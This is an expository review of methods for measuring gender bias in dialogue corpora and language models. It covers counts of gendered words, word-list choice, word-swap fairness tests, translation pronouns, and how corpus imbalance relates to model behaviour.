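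Words that no list of gendered words would contain can also have gender associations. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan (2026) used 12 language models to estimate whether each of about 100,000 English words and phrases was associated more with men or with women. People had rated these terms from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). In all 12 models, the more abstract terms were associated more with men. The most feminine tenth of the terms had an average rating of 3.42, and the most masculine tenth 2.83. Among single words, the pattern remained after the researchers excluded nouns for people and words with a gender in their meaning.

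The association is weak, with an average correlation of −0.174, so gender accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. One model showed a slight reversal for single words. A count of words such as "king" and "queen" would not detect the association even if it were strong.

Numbers matter because an imbalance in them can produce an association by itself. In the same study, Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan collected about 11 million Google images for 40,000 words and found that people appear more often in the pictures for abstract words, and that most of these people are men. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people in online pictures are men. If 60 of 100 pictures for "justice" show a person, 42 will show a man and 18 a woman. If 10 of 100 pictures for "rock" show a person, 7 will show a man and 3 a woman. "Justice" then appears with a man six times as often as "rock" does,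 although nobody chose a man because the subject was justice. The researchers showed this effect for pictures, and it may or may not work the same way in dialogue.

### Who is worse off

Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, examined 146 papers on bias in language technology to see which harms motivated them. They distinguish allocational harms, in which a system unfairly denies a group jobs or other resources, from representational harms, in which it stereotypes a group, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Sixteen per cent gave a vague motivation or none. Thirty papers mentioned allocational harms, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

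Blodgett and colleagues include the LIGHT paper among the 146 and classify its motivation as "vague/unstated" and its method as "questionable correlations", meaning links between a system's behaviour and language associated with a social group. The first label fits the paper's introduction, where Dinan and colleagues warn that chatbots could repeat and worsen social biases but don't say who would be harmed or how. They are more specific about the personas, objecting to female characters whom writers define by their relation to men or confine to housework.

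That discussion suggests two possible harms to players. A woman playing the game may meet few female characters, and those she meets may mostly cook and clean. The male share of gendered words is a reasonable rough measure of the first harm, although counting characters would be more direct. It doesn't measure the second harm.

Blodgett and colleagues also give a reason to take the first harm seriously. They describe the hope behind gender-fair language, which is that reducing asymmetries in how people talk about women and men will reduce asymmetries in their social standing. If that hope is justified, a lopsided count matters even when every description is respectful. Neither they nor Dinan and colleagues test whether it is justified.

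Blodgett and colleagues' survey covers work available before May 2020 and doesn't include the MDGender paper. In that paper, Dinan and colleagues write that unwanted gender bias can lead to "poor user experiences" and that they want language tools to be safer and fairer. This is about as vague as the LIGHT paper's introduction, but the three roles help identify who is harmed. Blodgett and colleagues complain that researchers use one term both for prejudice expressed in a text and for prejudice against its author. The labels ABOUT and AS separate the two, which matters because an insult about a woman needs a different remedy from a system that works badly for women who write to it.

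The MDGender paper defines bias as a statistical difference, and one defence of this definition is that it needs no theory of harm. Blodgett and colleagues allow for this defence to some extent, because they excluded studies that only use language technology to measure social bias in text. But Dinan and colleagues also want to reduce the differences they find, and their definition gives no basis for choosing which ones to reduce.

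### How much the list matters

A researcher who has settled on a target and a harm still has to choose the words. *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) gathered 178 word lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers used lists from earlier research on bias, and seven used words extracted from a corpus. Other lists came from psychology, government records or the researchers themselves. Antoniak and Mimno often couldn't find out why researchers had chosen particular words.

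Some of the lists included the associations the researchers were trying to measure. One list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether a corpus links women with housework would partly measure whether it links women with mothers. One list for ugliness, which its authors had checked with crowdworkers, included "fat" and "wrinkled".

Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by training word embeddings on online book reviews and measuring how close six published lists of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels but widely varying results for reviews of history and biography, so the choice of list could determine whether a researcher concluded that one genre portrays women more negatively than the other. One of the six "female" lists included "baker", "counselor" and "nanny",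 none of which specifies a gender.

Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated the work. They had to rewrite all the code because the original wasn't public, and they reproduced most of the results, including the wide variation between lists of female words. When two lists had similar meanings, it was harder to find a clear direction separating them, but this pattern was less general than it had seemed. It held in Wikipedia and newspaper text, but barely, if at all, in the book reviews.

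Both studies tested embeddings, but plain counts can also depend on the word list. The two dictionaries that Seaborn and colleagues used gave nearly the same result for ReDial, but for MASSIVE one found more male words and the other more female words. Eaton and Naghavi's female-heavy results for LIGHT suggest that larger imbalances can depend on the list too, if a different list was the reason for them.

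Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where a word list came from, trying alternatives and publishing every word. Seaborn and colleagues did better by that standard than Dinan and colleagues, because they used a second dictionary and printed the most common matches. But Seaborn and colleagues got the origins of the first list wrong, a kind of mistake that becomes likely as a list passes from one study to another.

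### People whom the lists leave out

A list of male and female words can't count anyone a writer calls "they". In the MDGender paper, Dinan and colleagues call a division into two genders "wholly inadequate" for measuring bias, and in the LIGHT paper they write that future work should use a more continuous representation of gender. The word counts in both papers still divide gendered words into male and female.

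Because "they" is not counted as a gendered pronoun, using it can change the measured balance between men and women. Suppose a text calls 60 people "he", 20 people "she" and 20 people "they". The male share of gendered pronouns is 75 per cent. If an editor changes 40 of the "he"s to "they", the share falls to 50 per cent, although the text mentions no more women than before. The change may be an improvement if the writer had used "he" for people of unknown gender, but it only hides the imbalance if those 40 people were particular men.

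Translation is a clear case where an even split between "he" and "she" is the wrong goal. *Translate With Care* (2025) tests translation programs on sentences where a program may have to pick a pronoun with no information about the person's gender. In these tests, Google Translate used "he" 75.33 per cent of the time and "she" 19.48 per cent. A program that alternated between the two would get a perfect score on per cent male bias, even though every pronoun would be a guess. The researchers treat neutral pronouns as the better answer. GPT-4 used them in 2.5 per cent of the cases that showed bias, and a smaller model with extra training for the task used them in 93.37 per cent.

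Adding "they" to the list would help only if a program, or a person, worked out what each "they" stands for.

### Comparing replies instead of counting words

Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2020), in *Does Gender Matter?*, criticise both Dinan papers for lacking an accurate definition of gender bias. Counting gendered words, they argue, confuses bias with reasonable differences between genders. They propose to change the gender of the words a chatbot receives and compare its replies. If C is a message with male words, C′ is the same message with female words, D is the chatbot and M is a score for its reply, then the chatbot is fair on that score when

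average of M(D(C)) = average of M(D(C′))

In "Does Gender Matter?", Liu et al. made 300,000 pairs of Twitter messages by replacing words such as "he" and "dad" with "she" and "mom". They tested two small chatbots, one that wrote its own replies and one that picked them from 500,000 tweets. Classifiers then labeled each reply as offensive or not and its tone as positive or negative. Liu et al. also counted words about careers and families in the replies.

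| | Written replies, male input | Written replies, female input | Picked replies, male input | Picked replies, female input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (%) | 36.8 | 40.1 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Positive (%) | 2.6 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Negative (%) | 0.71 | 1.15 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 3.4 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 21.6 | 35.1 | 137.8 | 146.6 |

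Only the difference in career words in the written replies could easily be due to chance. With 300,000 pairs, though, even very small differences are statistically significant, so their size matters more than their significance. The increase of about three percentage points in offensive replies is the most worrying result, and it appeared in both chatbots.

Liu and colleagues conclude that women receive more offensive replies, but their test doesn't quite show that, because most of the swapped words describe the person under discussion. In one example, a user remarks that "she has a really cute laugh", and the chatbot answers that she is "also kinda evil". The insult is about a woman, but the user who receives it could be of any gender. Liu and colleagues mostly measured what the MDGender paper calls ABOUT (the gender of the person discussed), but described the result as if it were TO (the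 gender of the person addressed).

Some of the swaps also change more than gender. Their list pairs "governor" with "matron", "bachelor" with "spinster" and "manager" with "manageress". A chatbot might respond differently to "spinster" because it is unflattering, and to "manageress" because it is rare. The definition also doesn't solve the problem they found in the Dinan papers, since it counts any average difference as unfair, even a reasonable one.

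Liu and colleagues' attempts to make the first chatbot fairer show why all such scores need careful interpretation. Adding word-swapped copies of the training conversations, as Dinan and colleagues had done, narrowed the gap in offensive replies from 3.3 points to 1.5. A second method pushed the chatbot's internal representations of paired words such as "he" and "she" closer together. The scores then became identical for both genders on every measure they reported, though they did not report diversity of wording. A chatbot that can hardly tell "he" from "she" is fair by this definition, but it may struggle to keep track of who it is talking about. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its replies may also become less varied.

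### Wider vocabularies and gendered languages

Other researchers have tried to get beyond short lists of male and female words. In 2022 Eric Smith, Adina Williams and colleagues at Meta, formerly Facebook, released HolisticBias, a collection of nearly 600 terms for describing people. Community members helped choose the terms, which cover 13 characteristics, including age, disability, religion and gender. Inserting the terms into sentence templates produces more than 450,000 prompts, which researchers can use to test how a chatbot responds to people the older lists omit, such as non-binary people. The prompts don't show how often a corpus mentions such people.

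*Marked Personas*, a 2023 paper by Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, includes a method called Marked Words that doesn't need a list of gendered words. Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe people from particular groups, such as Asian women, then looked for words that were significantly more common in these descriptions than in those of a default group, such as white people or men. The method is unrelated to the "marked words" that Seaborn and colleagues counted with a dictionary.

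The method finds stereotypes that sound like compliments, such as "petite" for Asian women and "resilient" for Black women. The models' descriptions contained more racial stereotypes than descriptions people wrote from the same prompts. The method therefore shows how text portrays women, which the LIGHT counts reveal little about. But because the researchers decide how many descriptions of each group to request, it can't detect that a model seldom mentions women when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

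Word counts have another problem in languages such as Spanish, where every noun has a grammatical gender. The word for "table" is feminine, so counting feminine words doesn't count women. Derner and colleagues (2024) had a large language model read each sentence, pick out the words that refer to people, and label their gender. In four collections of Spanish text, they found between four and six male references for every female one. Unlike a word list, the model can use context, but it can't remove the ambiguity of masculine plurals, which Spanish speakers also use for mixed groups. These plurals may account for part of the gap.

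### From the corpus to the model

People worry about skewed training data mainly because they expect it to produce skewed behaviour. The LIGHT experiments leave this uncertain because their amplification result did not reappear in the reproduction. Recent results for other kinds of model are mixed.

The best evidence in favour comes from Trhlik and colleagues, who changed the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. They added word-swapped copies of sentences to the BabyLM corpus, which balanced it and made it 59 per cent larger. They measured bias by how often a model preferred stereotyped sentences to their counterparts, and training on the balanced corpus clearly reduced this preference. To check whether the extra text alone was responsible, they trained another model on a corpus with the same number of randomly chosen sentences duplicated, which reduced the preference only a little.

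The tests in this experiment don't count gendered words in replies, so they avoid the circularity of the LIGHT results. But reversing genders changes two things at once. If the original corpus has nine male doctors and one female doctor, the enlarged corpus has ten of each, which raises both the number of women and the share of women among doctors. To find out whether numbers matter by themselves, a researcher would have to add sentences about women without changing the mix of roles.

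*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) found that the ratio of masculine to feminine forms of a word in the training data is a poor guide to which form a model will choose. The study looked at programs that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. In Italian, the translation of "I have become a student" requires either "diventata", for a woman, or "diventato", for a man. On average, masculine forms made up 68 to 71 per cent of such words in the training data. Yet between 86 and 92 per cent of the feminine forms the programs chose were less common in the training data than their masculine counterparts, so the programs were not simply choosing the more common form of each word. They had evidently picked up information about the speaker from the voice.

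The overall surplus of masculine forms may still have had an effect. When Conti and colleagues removed the sound, the program strongly favoured masculine forms. With the sound, it got the gender wrong for 19 to 23 per cent of the words that women used about themselves and 6 to 9 per cent of those that men did. A second design, trained on the same dataset, had much higher error rates of 50 to 61 per cent for women and 23 to 28 per cent for men, a difference that a corpus count could not have predicted.

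*Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares text models in a similar way. The researchers trained two kinds of model on the same data, one to fill in missing words and the other to predict the next word. They then had both choose a pronoun for a sentence. Both favoured male pronouns, but the models trained to fill in missing words were much more likely to choose a neutral one. Larger models of both kinds tended to use more female pronouns. The size of the male skew therefore depended on the model and its training method, though its direction did not change.

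A word count may also not agree with other measures of bias. In Smith and Williams's tests of BlenderBot, the classifier score and the word gap sometimes moved in opposite directions. Other measures don't always agree with each other either. Trhlik and colleagues note that earlier studies found only a limited correlation between tests of a model's preferences and tests of its performance on real tasks. They averaged the results of two stereotype tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, because each captures only part of a model's behaviour. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) examines the gender questions in the same two tests and calls for more robust measures.

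None of these studies compares per cent male bias with another measure across several dialogue corpora. The six corpora that Dinan and colleagues counted would be a good start because their male shares range from 50 to 73 per cent. A researcher could train the same chatbot on equal amounts of text from each and run a word-swap test like Liu and colleagues'. If the chatbots trained on the most male-heavy corpora also treated women worst, a simple count would be a useful early warning. Six corpora are too few for a precise estimate, and they differ in subject as well as male share, so it would help to repeat the experiment with versions of one corpus that differ only in how many women they mention.
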